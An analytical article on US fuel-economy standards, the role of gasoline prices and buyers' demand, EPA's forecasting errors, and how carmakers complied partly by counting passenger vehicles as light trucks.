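A hybrid adds a larger battery and an electric motor, which recovers energy during braking and helps the engine when the car speeds up. Strong hybrids, unlike mild ones, can travel short distances on the motor alone. Honda introduced the first hybrid in America, the Insight, for the 2000 model year. Hybrids lost market share between 2010 and 2016, then grew quickly once companies offered them in sport utility vehicles. In 2024, fewer than a quarter of hybrids were sedans or wagons.

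In 2024, strong hybrids averaged 35.5 mpg. Mild hybrids averaged 23.9 mpg, less than the 26.8 mpg for ordinary gasoline vehicles without stop-start. Mild hybrid systems do save fuel, but carmakers put many of them in large vehicles with six or eight cylinders, so these averages are a poor measure of how much fuel each technology saves.

EPA rates battery-electric cars by how far they travel on as much energy as a gallon of gasoline contains. By that measure, the 2024 models averaged 99.9 mpg. Their average range on one charge was 292 miles, almost four times that of 2011, when the Nissan Leaf went on sale.

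Carmakers also made some vehicles lighter, notably by using aluminium bodies for pickups, which weighed less in 2024 than at their peak of 5,485 pounds in 2014. Across the market, the shift from sedans to sport utility vehicles and, to a much smaller extent, heavier batteries added more weight than these changes saved.

### Gasoline cars and electric cars

Gasoline vehicles, including ordinary hybrids, account for about 85 percent of the reduction in new vehicles' fuel use per mile since 2004. The average new vehicle used 5.2 gallons per 100 miles in 2004 and 3.7 in 2024. Without plug-in vehicles, the 2024 figure would have been 3.9.

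Plug-in vehicles mattered much more towards the end. Average mileage rose by 2.3 mpg between 2019 and 2024. Plug-ins were only 1.7 percent of new vehicles in 2019, and a rough calculation suggests that other vehicles averaged about 24.6 mpg that year. This implies that vehicles other than plug-ins improved by about 1 mpg in five years, and that plug-ins supplied a little over half of the gain.

Of the 14 largest carmakers, 13 raised their average fuel economy between 2019 and 2024, but seven of those averages would have fallen without plug-ins. BMW's average rose 2.8 mpg overall but fell slightly with plug-ins excluded. Toyota gained 3.3 mpg, the most of any large company, and did well with or without plug-ins because it built so many strong hybrids.

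| New vehicles, 2024 | Average mpg | Without plug-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Sedans and wagons | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| Sport utility vehicles classed as cars | 39.2 | 30.2 |
| Sport utility vehicles classed as trucks | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Minivans and vans | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| Pickups | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| All | 27.2 | 25.6 |

CAFE gave companies some reason to sell electric cars, but it was not the only one, and its separate effect is hard to measure. For much of this period, buyers could claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500, and California required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles. Tesla sells only electric cars, so it had no gasoline fleet to improve. Demand was also unsteady. The battery-electric share of new vehicles fell from 9.8 percent in 2023 to 7.2 percent in 2024, when average mileage rose by only 0.1 mpg.

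### A change of direction more than of speed

From 2004 to 2024, the average new vehicle's mileage rose by 41 percent, its horsepower by 23 percent and its weight by 6 percent. In the two decades before that, power and weight had risen while mileage fell. The average 2024 vehicle had 258 horsepower and weighed 4,354 pounds, close to the heaviest on record.

Excluding plug-ins, 2024 vehicles had about 17 percent more power and 4 percent more weight than those of 2004. Based on Knittel's elasticities for cars, these increases would have lowered mileage by about 6 percent, but mileage rose by 33 percent. This suggests that technology alone would have raised mileage by roughly 40 percent over the twenty years, or 1.7 percent a year. Carmakers used more than four-fifths of that improvement to save fuel.

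That pace is close to the 1.8 or 1.9 percent a year that Knittel found for 1980–2006. The estimate is probably a little low, since light trucks grew from under half of the market to two-thirds, and trucks tend to use more fuel than cars of the same weight and power. Even so, these figures are far below the 4.5 percent a year that regulators planned in 2012.

EPA's engine data support the same conclusion. For fifty years, gasoline engines have gained about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch each year, whether or not the standards were rising. After 2004, carmakers kept improving their engines at about the same rate but began to use the improvements differently. Some of that change could be due to rising gasoline prices rather than rising standards, so Klier and Linn later tried to separate the two effects.

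### What the regulators got wrong

In 2016 the agencies reviewed the 2022–2025 standards, as promised. EPA's *Proposed Determination on the Appropriateness of the Model Year 2022-2025 Light-Duty Vehicle* (2016) concluded that carmakers could comply mostly by improving gasoline engines and transmissions, with very few strong hybrids or electric cars. EPA based this on a model of a low-cost way to meet the 2025 limit, which it also ran with different assumptions. The table compares the result with EPA's preliminary figures for 2025, which are based on carmakers' production plans.

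| Technology | Main 2016 projection for 2025 | Range under other assumptions | Preliminary 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbocharged gasoline engines | 34% | 31–41% | 44.8% |
| Eight or more gears, or continuously variable | 93% | 92–94% | 81% |
| Stop-start, except in hybrids | 15% | 12–39% | 55.4% |
| Mild hybrids | 18% | 16–27% | 5.1% |
| Strong hybrids | 2% | 2–3% | 14.0% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 2% | 2% | 2.4% |
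| Battery-electric cars | 3% | 2–4% | 9.8% |

The projection for transmissions was more accurate than it looks, since battery-electric cars don't need several gears. EPA's largest error was on strong hybrids. It expected companies to choose the cheaper mild systems, but they chose strong hybrids instead. EPA also underestimated stop-start and battery-electric cars. In each of these cases, the outcome fell outside the range EPA had tested.

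EPA admitted in 2016 that it had not foreseen in 2012 how widely companies would use continuously variable transmissions or Atkinson-cycle engines, which get high efficiency without a turbocharger. These engines compress the fuel-air mixture more and use a variant of the normal engine cycle that extracts more work from each charge of fuel. In July 2016 the agencies thought that 44 percent of new vehicles might have such engines by 2025. By November EPA had reduced that estimate to 27 percent, with a range from 5 to 41 percent.

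CAFE and EPA's limits were performance standards, so companies that preferred strong hybrids could build them regardless of the forecast. The forecasting errors did more to distort estimates of what the standards would cost than to restrict which technology companies could use.

In 2012 NHTSA expected the new standards to add $1,250 to $1,400 to the price of an average 2025 vehicle, compared with one that met the 2016 standards. Four years later EPA put the cost at $875, with a range from $800 to $1,115. EPA's estimate covers only the step from the 2021 standards to the 2025 standards, so the two figures are not comparable. EPA also reported that the technologies it had expected in 2012 were turning out cheaper and more effective. Mary Nichols, who chaired the California Air Resources Board (CARB), agreed in CARB's *California and federal partners release draft technical assessment report*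 that costs were "lower for many technologies than we originally thought".

Both agencies were judging their own rules, and engineers had estimated these costs without seeing what companies paid. A more independent review, published in 2015 by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, found the agencies' analysis thorough on the whole. Its estimates for some technologies were less optimistic, including the savings from small turbocharged engines. The Academies' next review, in 2021, covered the period to 2035 and gave electric cars a far larger role than EPA had in 2016.

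### Mileage and compliance by 2025

In 2016, EPA expected the 2025 fleet to average about 36 mpg in real driving. Its preliminary figure for 2025 is 28.1 mpg, even though companies sold several times as many strong hybrids and battery-electric cars as EPA had projected.

The popularity of trucks explains only part of the shortfall. EPA's 2016 projection assumed that 53 percent of new vehicles would be cars. With that mix and the actual mileage of each class, the 2025 average would be about 30 mpg, still 6 mpg below the projection. A larger reason is that the agencies weakened the standards in 2020, before the steepest increases took effect, so carmakers no longer had to meet the targets EPA had modelled. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether carmakers could have reached 36 mpg mostly with gasoline engines, as EPA believed.

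Companies complied with the early standards. The industry did better than EPA's greenhouse-gas limits required in each model year from 2012 to 2015, while gasoline prices were falling and sales reached a record 17.5 million vehicles in 2015. Comparable figures for 2024 are harder to find because EPA dropped the compliance section from its annual report in February 2026, when it repealed its limits. In September 2026, following a December 2025 proposal, NHTSA's administrator signed a final rule that lowered the CAFE standards for model years 2022 to 2031.

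## Was it the standards, fuel prices or buyers' demand?

All three mattered, but at different times. High gasoline prices explain much of the improvement in American cars' fuel economy up to about 1980. The standards then helped keep it from falling when gasoline became cheap, and after 2003 they made carmakers adopt fuel-saving technology faster. When neither the law nor the price of fuel gave companies a reason to save more fuel, they built the bigger and faster vehicles that buyers wanted.

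The separate effects of fuel prices and the standards are hard to measure because the standards rose when gasoline was expensive, so average mileage follows both. The oil shock of 1973–74 raised fuel prices and led Congress to pass EPCA. The standards barely changed in the 1990s, when gasoline was cheap, and the next round came just after prices rose in the 2000s. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, suspects that politicians raise the standards partly to show voters they are doing something about the price of gasoline.

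Carmakers' actual mileage also influenced the standards. For example, NHTSA lowered the car standard for 1986 to 1989 to suit GM and Ford. The standards and mileage match closely partly because regulators adjusted the standards to what carmakers were achieving.

The "gas guzzler" tax also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the standards. It applied in 1980 to cars getting less than 15 mpg and by 1986 to those getting less than 22.5, but never to light trucks. Greene thinks it probably reduced sales of the least efficient cars, but notes that nobody seems to have studied its effect on car design.

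### What each explanation predicts

Fuel prices affect fuel economy by changing what people buy, but buyers also want things that have little to do with gasoline, such as room and power. The table shows what one would expect in each period if standards, fuel prices or buyers' other preferences had been the dominant cause.

| Period | Standards | Fuel prices | Buyers' other wants |
|---|---|---|---|
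| 1978–85 | Cars improve more than light trucks, and continue after gasoline gets cheaper | Cars and trucks both improve, then slip back | Buyers return to large cars as soon as they can afford the fuel |
| Freeze, 1985 to early 2000s | Fleets that struggle to comply stay close to the standard | Mileage falls with the price of gasoline | Better technology goes into power and size |
| 2003–08 | Light trucks improve first | Cars and trucks both improve | Power and weight keep rising |
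| After 2014 | Mileage holds or rises | Mileage falls | Buyers keep moving to sport utility vehicles |

Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, give NHTSA's averages for American-built cars. (The 1985 figures are higher than the ones reported at the time.)

| Model year | Standard, mpg | Chrysler | Ford | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
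| 1980 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| 1982 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 25.0 | 24.6 |
| 1983 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| 1985 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| 1988 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| 1992 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 26.8 |

In 1980, all three companies beat the standard by more than 2 mpg, apparently because gasoline prices had jumped. In 1983, Ford and GM fell below the standard. Over the next two years both raised their mileage by about 2 mpg even though gasoline was getting cheaper, so the standards seem to have caused that increase.

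The standards may have influenced carmakers even in years when their cars beat them, because companies design cars years ahead. Henderson thought carmakers had planned their 1982 models with the higher standards of later years in mind. Sales of light trucks were already booming, which suggested to him that buyers wanted larger and more powerful vehicles than the cars on offer.

### A carmaker with two targets

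Greene (1990), in *CAFE OR PRICE?*, used the mileage of 15 manufacturer fleets from 1978 to 1989 to compare the two influences. He assumed that each carmaker had two targets. One was the standard, S, and the other was the mileage that buyers would choose at current gasoline prices, M. Missing either target cost the company money, and the cost grew with the square of the miss:

cost = a(mpg − S)² + b(mpg − M)²

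Here a is the weight of missing the standard and b is the weight of missing what buyers want. The cost is lowest where a small change in mileage no longer affects it, which means that the derivative is zero:

2a(mpg − S) + 2b(mpg − M) = 0

Dividing by 2 and collecting the terms in mpg gives

mpg = (aS + bM) ÷ (a + b)

The company chooses a weighted average of the standard and the mileage buyers want. Suppose the standard is 27.5 mpg, buyers want 22 mpg, and missing the standard counts twice as much as missing what buyers want. The company's fleet then averages (2 × 27.5 + 22) ÷ 3 = 25.7 mpg. If more expensive gasoline raises the mileage buyers want by 2 mpg, the fleet average rises to 26.3 mpg. If NHTSA raises the standard by 2 mpg instead, the average rises to 27.0 mpg.

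Greene concluded that the standards had significantly constrained many manufacturers and were "perhaps twice as important an influence as gasoline prices". In a later review, he wrote that they had constrained every domestic company and some foreign ones. He also tested whether the standards had started to matter only in 1983, when Ford and GM first fell short, and found no sign of a change. But the test may have missed a change because it had little data. Fifteen fleets over twelve years provide at most 180 observations, only 75 of them from before 1983.

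The quadratic cost is a simplification. The legal fine rises in proportion to the shortfall, and there is no penalty for beating the standard. The formula therefore doesn't suit Honda or Toyota, which always beat the standard by a wide margin. It also assumes that every company faces the same kind of trade-off. But Jacobsen, an economist who modelled CAFE's costs, stresses that some carmakers ignore the standard because they easily exceed it, some just meet it, and some prefer to pay the fine. In 1991 Mercedes-Benz paid $17.6 million in fines and BMW paid $14.9 million, according to Glazer and Lave.

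A more serious problem is that the car standard rose every year until 1985, so anything else that improved steadily in those years, such as engine technology, could be mistaken for an effect of the standard. Comparing companies helps, but only if technology would have spread through them at similar speeds without the standard.

### The case for fuel prices

In 1986, Brookings Institution economist Robert Crandall and several co-authors argued that the early gains would have happened without CAFE. According to the Mackinac Center's summary of their argument, mileage improved by more than 20 percent between 1973 and 1976, before any standard applied, and improved faster in 1973–77 than in 1978–84. Crandall's group calculated what companies would have done in response to fuel prices alone and concluded that the industry's improvement up to 1983 was "very close to what would have been expected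 without the CAFE standards".

Other evidence also suggests that the market drove some of the efficiency gains. GM, Ford and Chrysler all beat the light-truck standard until 1983. Glazer and Lave report that NHTSA itself credited the market with most of the reduction in car weight after 1975.

Some of the improvement in fuel economy before 1978 had little to do with either gasoline prices or CAFE. Catalytic converters, which many companies introduced on their 1975 models, let engineers stop controlling pollution in ways that wasted fuel, so cars regained mileage they had lost to earlier emission controls.

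The price increase also seems too small to explain the whole gain. Glazer and Lave put the rise in the real price of gasoline at about 50 percent in the eight years after the 1973 embargo. Greene estimated that for carmakers that the standards did not constrain, a 1 percent rise in the price of gasoline eventually raised mileage by about 0.2 percent, an elasticity of 0.2. At that rate, a 50 percent rise would have taken the average car from 14.2 mpg in 1973 to 15.4. Some earlier studies found an elasticity of about 0.5, which would give 17.4 mpg. American-built cars averaged 24.2 mpg in 1981. The elasticity would have to be about 1.3 for prices to explain all of that gain.

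This calculation could understate the effect of gasoline prices for two reasons. Companies plan for the prices they expect, and around 1980 the Department of Energy was forecasting much higher ones. Also, the carmakers that CAFE didn't constrain mostly sold small cars already, so they had less room to improve than the Detroit carmakers. But for prices to explain the improvement, their effect would still have to be much larger than most studies find.

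Light trucks are a useful comparison because their owners paid the same price for gasoline as car owners, but the trucks had looser standards. By Greene's figures, American-built cars lost 1,070 pounds, or 24 percent of their weight, between 1975 and 1983, while American-built light trucks lost 250 pounds, or 6 percent. If fuel prices had driven the redesign of cars, trucks should have lost more weight than they did. The comparison isn't perfect, because many people bought trucks to carry loads, and the gas guzzler tax gave companies another reason to make cars lighter.

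Greene also accuses some of CAFE's critics of contradicting themselves. They blame the standards for making cars lighter and therefore more dangerous, but attribute the improvement in mileage to fuel prices. Cars lost most of the weight before 1983, when the standards supposedly had no effect. If CAFE made cars lighter in those years, it must also have raised their mileage.

Foreign countries went through the same oil shocks without CAFE. According to Glazer and Lave, the average mileage of all cars on American roads rose by 45 percent between 1973 and 1989, while in Germany it rose from 21.9 to only 22.4 mpg and in France it fell slightly. But Europeans already paid high fuel taxes, so a rise in the price of oil increased their pump prices by a smaller percentage. They also had less fuel to save because they already drove small cars.

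Henderson drew the opposite lesson from Europe, where expensive gasoline had produced efficient cars without a standard. European cars averaged about 25 mpg in the mid-1970s, with gasoline at around $2 a gallon in 1984 dollars. Americans paid about 40 percent less in 1985, so he reasoned that without CAFE they would be buying cars that averaged in the "low 20s". If that means 22 mpg, CAFE would account for a little over a third of the gain between 1973 and 1985, and fuel prices and other factors for the rest. The estimate is rough, but even Henderson, a determined opponent of the standards, believed they had raised mileage by several miles per gallon.

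### Did standards or prices speed up technology?

Knittel used 26 annual observations from 1981 to 2006 to test whether the efficiency frontier moved faster when gasoline was expensive or when the standard was rising.

| Effect on yearly progress | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: log of real gasoline price | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Cars: percentage change in car standard | 0.114 | 0.058 |
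| Trucks: log of real gasoline price | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Trucks: percentage change in truck standard | −0.189 | 0.194 |

For cars, the price coefficient is 0.030, more than three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. By this estimate, doubling the price of gasoline adds about 2 percentage points to the year's technical progress (0.030 × ln 2 = 0.021). The coefficient for the standard is significant only at the 10 percent level. Raising the standard by 10 percent in one year would add about 1.1 points.

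These coefficients fit the slowdown after 1985 quite well. The standard rose by an average of 6.6 percent a year between 1980 and 1985, which would have added about 0.75 percentage points a year to progress. The 30 percent fall in the real price of gasoline between 1980 and 2004 would have subtracted about 1.1 points. Without further increases in the standard, and with cheaper gasoline, yearly progress would have slowed by about 1.8 points. Knittel's estimate of yearly progress in cars fell by about 2 points.

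The regression provides little evidence about trucks. Their technology advanced no faster when the truck standard rose, and the negative coefficient is too imprecise to interpret. Progress in trucks correlated more strongly with changes in the car standard (0.27) than with changes in the truck standard (0.05), possibly because companies put technology developed for cars into their trucks.

Knittel warns that it is "easy to push these results too far". With 26 observations and two causes that rose and fell together, a few unusual years can change the answer. The regression also measures only how fast technology improved, not whether companies used it to save fuel. Knittel notes that studies of other products have also found both effects. For example, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found in 1999 that electricity prices and efficiency standards both sped up progress in room air conditioners.

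### Comparing companies under the same rule

The best evidence that standards changed carmakers' behavior comes from comparing companies. A new standard requires much more of some companies than of others, and Klier and Linn (2014) used this difference in *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption*. They measured how stringent the standard was for each company as the gap between its fuel use in 2000 and the level required.

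Suppose two truck makers each improve their technology by 1.5 percent a year before a new rule. The one that already nearly complies continues at that pace, while the one far from complying speeds up to 3 percent a year. If gasoline prices affected both companies equally, the extra 1.5 percentage points must have come from the rule.

Klier and Linn used data on more than 1,300 vehicle versions a year from 2000 to 2012. They first estimated how each model's frontier moved, allowing for larger movements when a company introduced a redesigned engine, which usually happens only every seven to ten years. Then they tested whether the frontier moved faster at companies facing tougher requirements after NHTSA raised the truck standards in 2003 and Congress passed EISA in 2007.

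Companies that faced tougher standards improved their technology faster. In 2007–09, truck technology improved by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and a company whose truck requirement was one standard deviation tougher than average improved by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect for cars appeared only in 2010–12 and was smaller, an extra 0.5 points a year on an average of 1.4 percent.

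The direction of technology also changed, at least for trucks. In 2007–09, companies whose truck requirements tightened by the same amount gave up torque and cut fuel use by about 5 percent, a gain of about 1 mpg. Klier and Linn found no clear change of this kind in cars.

The two companies in the example might respond differently to gasoline prices. A company far below the standard probably sells vehicles that use a lot of fuel, which lose the most buyers when fuel gets expensive. Klier and Linn therefore compared vehicles in the same part of the market that had started with similar fuel use. They also checked whether fuel prices or the recession had driven inefficient models off the market or shifted sales toward particular companies. Neither seemed to explain the result, and adding gasoline prices directly to the equation didn't change it.

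The timing also suggests that the standards mattered. From 2003 to 2009, companies facing tougher standards sped up technological change in their trucks but not in their cars. Gasoline prices were rising for both, but NHTSA at first tightened only the truck standards.

The method measures the difference between companies under more and less pressure, so it misses anything a standard made all of them do equally. It also cannot show whether companies had moved to a permanently faster pace or made a single jump. The effect on trucks was smaller and less certain in 2010–12, when GM and Chrysler were also recovering from bankruptcy.

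In *The effect of vehicle fuel economy standards on technology adoption*, the published version of their 2014 paper, Klier and Linn (2016) confirm that recent standards in America and Europe affected both the rate and the direction of technology adoption. They are more cautious about the power drivers lost, calling the loss only "economically significant", whereas in 2014 they valued it about as highly as the fuel saved.

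### What buyers will pay to save fuel

Greene argues that buyers have little reason to care about fuel economy, even if they calculate the savings perfectly. That would weaken carmakers' incentive to offer efficient cars when gasoline is expensive. Someone who saves $200 a year on fuel might value that at about $1,500 over the life of the car, but would pay most of it back in a higher purchase price. Using carmakers' cost estimates from the early 1990s, Greene calculated that the net benefit to a buyer varied by less than $100 over a range of about 5 mpg. With the Department of Energy's estimates, it varied by slightly more than $100 over 10 mpg.

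Greene's calculation assumes that buyers discount future savings by 20 percent a year. At a lower rate, fuel saved late in a car's life would count for more, making higher mileage more attractive. But the calculation still explains why a company might hesitate to redesign its whole range for better mileage. The National Research Council agreed in *Automotive Fuel Economy* (1992) that a rational buyer "may be relatively indifferent" to large differences in mileage, and thought this indifference made it hard to force technology except through a standard.

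Economists have also tried to infer from used-car prices how much buyers pay for fuel savings. If buyers value the savings fully, a rise in gasoline prices should reduce the price of an inefficient car by its full extra fuel cost. Glazer and Lave cite a 1986 study by James Kahn in which $1,000 a year in extra running costs reduced a car's price by only $370 to $500. Even if the $1,000 were the total for the car's remaining life, buyers would be counting at most half of the savings.

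Other studies suggest that buyers give more weight to fuel costs. Henderson cites George Daly and Thomas Mayor, who found in 1983 that inefficient cars lost substantial value relative to efficient ones after both oil shocks of the 1970s. The used-car prices they studied also implied that buyers expected gasoline to get cheaper after 1980, which it did. Klier and Linn used a discount rate of 10 percent a year, which they say is within the range estimated in a 2013 study of new and used car purchases by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer. That rate does not imply that buyers are unusually impatient.

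However, surveys from 2004 and 2011 suggest that car buyers are impatient. The surveys, which Greene (2012) used in a presentation, asked people about either a car that would save $400 a year in fuel or one that would cost $1,200 more. The answers implied that people wanted to recover the extra cost within about four years at most. Greene had put the expected life of a 1990 car at 13.7 years, so such a buyer ignores most of the savings. He attributes this partly to uncertainty. A driver's own mileage will differ from the label, nobody knows what gasoline will cost, and people tend to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

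Buyers probably consider much of the fuel they will save when choosing a car, but estimates differ too much to show that they consider all of it. How much they value those savings affects how far fuel prices alone could have raised mileage. It matters less for whether the standards worked, since a standard can force a company to raise mileage whether or not its customers value the savings.

Companies may also respond slowly to prices even when buyers want efficient cars. Glazer and Lave illustrate this with an investment that costs 100 and will return either 80 or 140, with equal probability. Investing now yields an average profit of 10. If the company waits until it knows the outcome, it can invest only when the return will be 140, which raises the average profit to 20. A carmaker unsure whether high gasoline prices will last has the same reason to delay an expensive new engine, but a standard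 with a deadline removes that option.

Greene argues that a standard makes it less risky to redesign a whole fleet, partly because of how buyers respond to prices. He cites estimates that a 1 percent price increase on a single model reduces its sales by about 5 percent, while the same increase on every new car reduces total sales by only about 1 percent.

Whether a vehicle gets new technology depends partly on how well it sells, as well as on how efficient buyers want it to be. A company can spread the cost of engineering a popular model over more sales. Klier, Zhou and Linn (2020), in *The effects of fuel prices and vehicle sales on fuel-saving technology adoption*, studied this effect in vehicles sold between 1997 and 2013. Because better technology can also make a model popular, they used changes in the population to isolate shifts in demand that the technology hadn't caused. An increase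 in sales of one standard deviation raised a vehicle's efficiency by 0.2 percent, compared with average progress of 1.4 percent a year.

Klier and colleagues also found that higher fuel prices led directly to more fuel-saving technology, because buyers were willing to pay more for it. They infer that a fuel tax would speed up adoption more than a standard would. This makes it hard to argue that fuel prices had little influence, though it is consistent with Klier and Linn's finding that standards had a real effect.

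### Two trillion gallons

*Two trillion gallons*, by Greene, Sims and Muratori (2020), gives the largest estimate of CAFE's effect. They calculated that fuel-economy improvements since 1975 had saved about 2 trillion gallons of gasoline by the end of 2018. They credited four-fifths of that, or 1.6 trillion gallons, to fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas standards, and one-fifth to gasoline prices.

The estimate of total fuel saved is much more reliable than the split between standards, fuel prices and buyers' demand. Greene and colleagues adjusted laboratory mileage for real driving and for the age of the cars on the road, and their results closely matched federal estimates from traffic counts and fuel-tax records. They also allowed for people driving more because each mile had become cheaper.

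To separate the effect of the standards from that of fuel prices, the researchers estimated how mileage would have changed in response to gasoline prices alone. Gabbatiss (2020), in *Fuel savings in US cars have 'cut 17bn tonnes of CO2'*, reports that they assumed a 10 percent rise in the price of gasoline would raise mileage by 2 to 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3, which is similar to Greene's 1990 estimate. They attributed the rest of the change in mileage to the standards.

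If the elasticity were twice as high, the share due to fuel prices would roughly double to two-fifths. Crediting the standards with the remainder also assumes that, without them, carmakers would have used none of 43 years of technical progress to save fuel except in response to prices. That is plausible for the late 1990s, when they used almost all of it for other things, but less so for the whole period, especially since Japanese companies were selling efficient cars that no standard had forced them to build.

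Greene defended the split to Gabbatiss by pointing out that gasoline prices rose and fell several times and were no easier to predict than a random walk. But a temporary price rise can have a lasting effect if carmakers don't undo their redesigns when gasoline gets cheaper. Leard, Linn and McConnell (2016), in *Fuel Prices, New Vehicle Fuel Economy, and Implications for Attribute-Based Standards*, found signs that car buyers respond more to rising prices than to falling or stable ones. Greene's earlier review cites a similar result for oil use in American transportation. A calculation that treats price rises and falls alike underestimates the effect of prices.

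Other economists accepted the overall saving but doubted that anyone could divide it precisely among its causes. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale told Gabbatiss that attribution "requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise", and Thomas Klier noted that the researchers called their split "educated guesses". A claim that the standards produced at least half of the saving would be easier to defend than a claim that they produced four-fifths.

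Some estimates of the gasoline CAFE saved are far smaller. The Mackinac Center cites the economist Pinelopi Goldberg, who calculated that abolishing CAFE in 1989 would have increased gasoline use by 19 million gallons a year at first and by 400 million, or 0.3 percent of national consumption, in the long run. Crandall's survey of other studies gave a middle estimate of 6.8 billion gallons saved from 1984 to 1989, or less than 1 percent of the gasoline used in those years.

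These figures differ so much mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Greene and colleagues compared actual mileage with what it would have been if cars had stayed as they were in 1975. Goldberg estimated what would happen if the standards disappeared after carmakers had already redesigned their cars. As Knittel notes, Goldberg holds vehicle designs and technology fixed, so companies respond to CAFE only by changing prices to sell more of one model and less of another. That kind of estimate leaves out most of what the standards could have achieved since 1975.

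### A verdict for each period

**1978–85.** Fuel prices probably mattered more than the standards up to 1980 and less after 1982. Ordinary improvements in engines helped throughout. Prices and standards also reinforced each other. The National Research Council suggested that CAFE had made companies prepare efficient cars before the second oil shock, so they were readier when buyers suddenly wanted them. Portney, Parry and colleagues, economists at Resources for the Future, also credit the standards "in concert with" rising gasoline prices. The evidence doesn't support Crandall's claim that mileage would have risen just as much without CAFE, but Greene's ratio of two to one is only a reasonable estimate.

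During the freeze, the standards kept car mileage from falling much, and buyers' tastes determined what new technology was used for. American-built cars averaged between 26.9 and 27.4 mpg in every year from 1986 to 1992, close to the standard, although gasoline was cheap. Without any standard, GM and Ford would probably have sold more large cars with big engines, though Goldberg's low estimate suggests that mileage would have fallen only slightly at first. Truck standards were weaker, so demand had more influence there, and buyers moved steadily from cars to trucks.

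From 2003 to 2008, fuel prices and the standards both had a clear effect. Knittel notes that the mileage of new vehicles rose by about 10 percent between 2004 and 2008, while gasoline prices rose by over 70 percent. Even if prices had produced the whole gain, the elasticity would be only 0.18, in line with Greene's estimate. Prices mainly changed what people bought. According to the Mackinac Center, cars went from 55 percent of production in 2002 to 67 percent in 2009. Klier and Linn compared companies and found that the new standards also sped up the improvement of light trucks.

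After 2014, cheaper gasoline slowed the improvement in fuel economy but did not reverse it. Buyers responded at first. Climate Solutions, an environmental group, reports that the average mileage of new vehicles sold fell by 0.7 mpg between August and December of one year, apparently 2014, as gasoline prices dropped. But Leard and colleagues estimate that the 25 percent fall in gasoline prices between 2014 and 2015 had only a modest effect on average mileage. By 2019 new vehicles averaged 24.9 mpg in real driving, compared with 20.1 in 2006. The standards are the most likely reason that gasoline vehicles kept their gains, though Klier and Linn's data end in 2012, so they cannot be used to confirm this.

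## How did carmakers comply without saving the intended fuel?

Carmakers met the standards without saving the intended fuel mainly by selling passenger vehicles that counted as light trucks, which had a lower standard than cars. They also earned credit for vehicles that could run on ethanol but rarely did, made some models heavy enough to be exempt, and could lower their targets by making vehicles larger. Most of this was legal. Congress or NHTSA had usually written these rules for other purposes, such as helping farmers or promoting a new fuel.

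### Passenger vehicles that counted as trucks

In 1975 Congress defined a passenger car as a vehicle made mainly to carry ten people or fewer, but excluded vehicles built for off-road use. It let the Secretary of Transportation set a lower standard for everything else, so that farmers and builders could still buy vehicles for heavy loads. MacKenzie, Bedsworth and Friedman (2005) explain in *Fuel Economy Fraud* how carmakers took advantage of NHTSA's detailed definitions. They wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wanted higher standards.

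Under a rule from the 1980s, a vehicle counted as a truck if its owner could remove the rear seats to leave a flat cargo floor. NHTSA adopted the rule after Chrysler pressed the agency to count minivans as trucks. Two decades later, the rule also covered the Chrysler PT Cruiser, Dodge Magnum and Ford Freestyle, which were essentially station wagons. A vehicle could also qualify as an off-road truck if it passed four of five tests of ground clearance and body angles and either had four-wheel drive or was rated above 6,000 pounds fully loaded. Subaru altered its 2005 Outback, including the sedan, just enough to qualify.

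From 1996 through 2004 the truck standard was 20.7 mpg, compared with 27.5 for cars, so a truck could use a third more fuel per mile. Counting a vehicle as a truck instead of a car could raise a company's average in both classes without saving any gasoline. Suppose a company makes 90,000 cars that average 27.5 mpg, 90,000 trucks that average 20.7, and 10,000 wagons that get 24. If the wagons count as cars, they lower the car average to 27.1 mpg and the company misses the standard. If they count as trucks, they raise the truck average to 21.0, and the company can sell more big pickups and still meet the standard.

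The table gives each type's share of new vehicles, from EPA, which applies today's definitions to every year.

| Type | 1980 | 2005 | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedans and wagons | 83.5% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Sport utility vehicles classed as cars | 0.0% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Sport utility vehicles classed as trucks | 1.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 45.4% |
| Minivans and vans | 2.1% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
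| Pickups | 12.7% | 14.5% | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| All light trucks | 16.5% | 44.4% | 35.6% | 62.5% |

By these definitions, light trucks first passed half of the market in 2018 and reached 65.7 percent in 2024. They already made up nearly half of sales in 2004 by the definitions used at the time. Starting in 2011, NHTSA classified many small two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars instead of trucks, which cut the truck share by about 10 percentage points.

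MacKenzie and colleagues calculated that if all light trucks had met the car standard, they would have used 16 billion fewer gallons of fuel in 2004, a reduction of about a quarter. That figure overstates evasion because it includes pickups and cargo vans that people bought for work. The same report suggests that about two-thirds of light trucks were really passenger vehicles, which would bring the figure closer to 11 billion gallons. The calculation also assumes that people would not have driven more once each mile became cheaper.

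### How much of the shift did the standard cause?

Carmakers had good reasons besides CAFE to promote these vehicles. They could build minivans and sport utility vehicles cheaply from existing van and pickup designs, and sell them at a large profit. Other laws also favoured trucks. The gas guzzler tax did not apply to them, and small businesses could deduct more of the cost of a vehicle rated above 6,000 pounds. In 2005 a business owner could save about $4,700 in taxes over six years by buying a $26,000 Ford Freestyle, or $7,800 in the first year alone by buying a Ford F-150 pickup at the same price.

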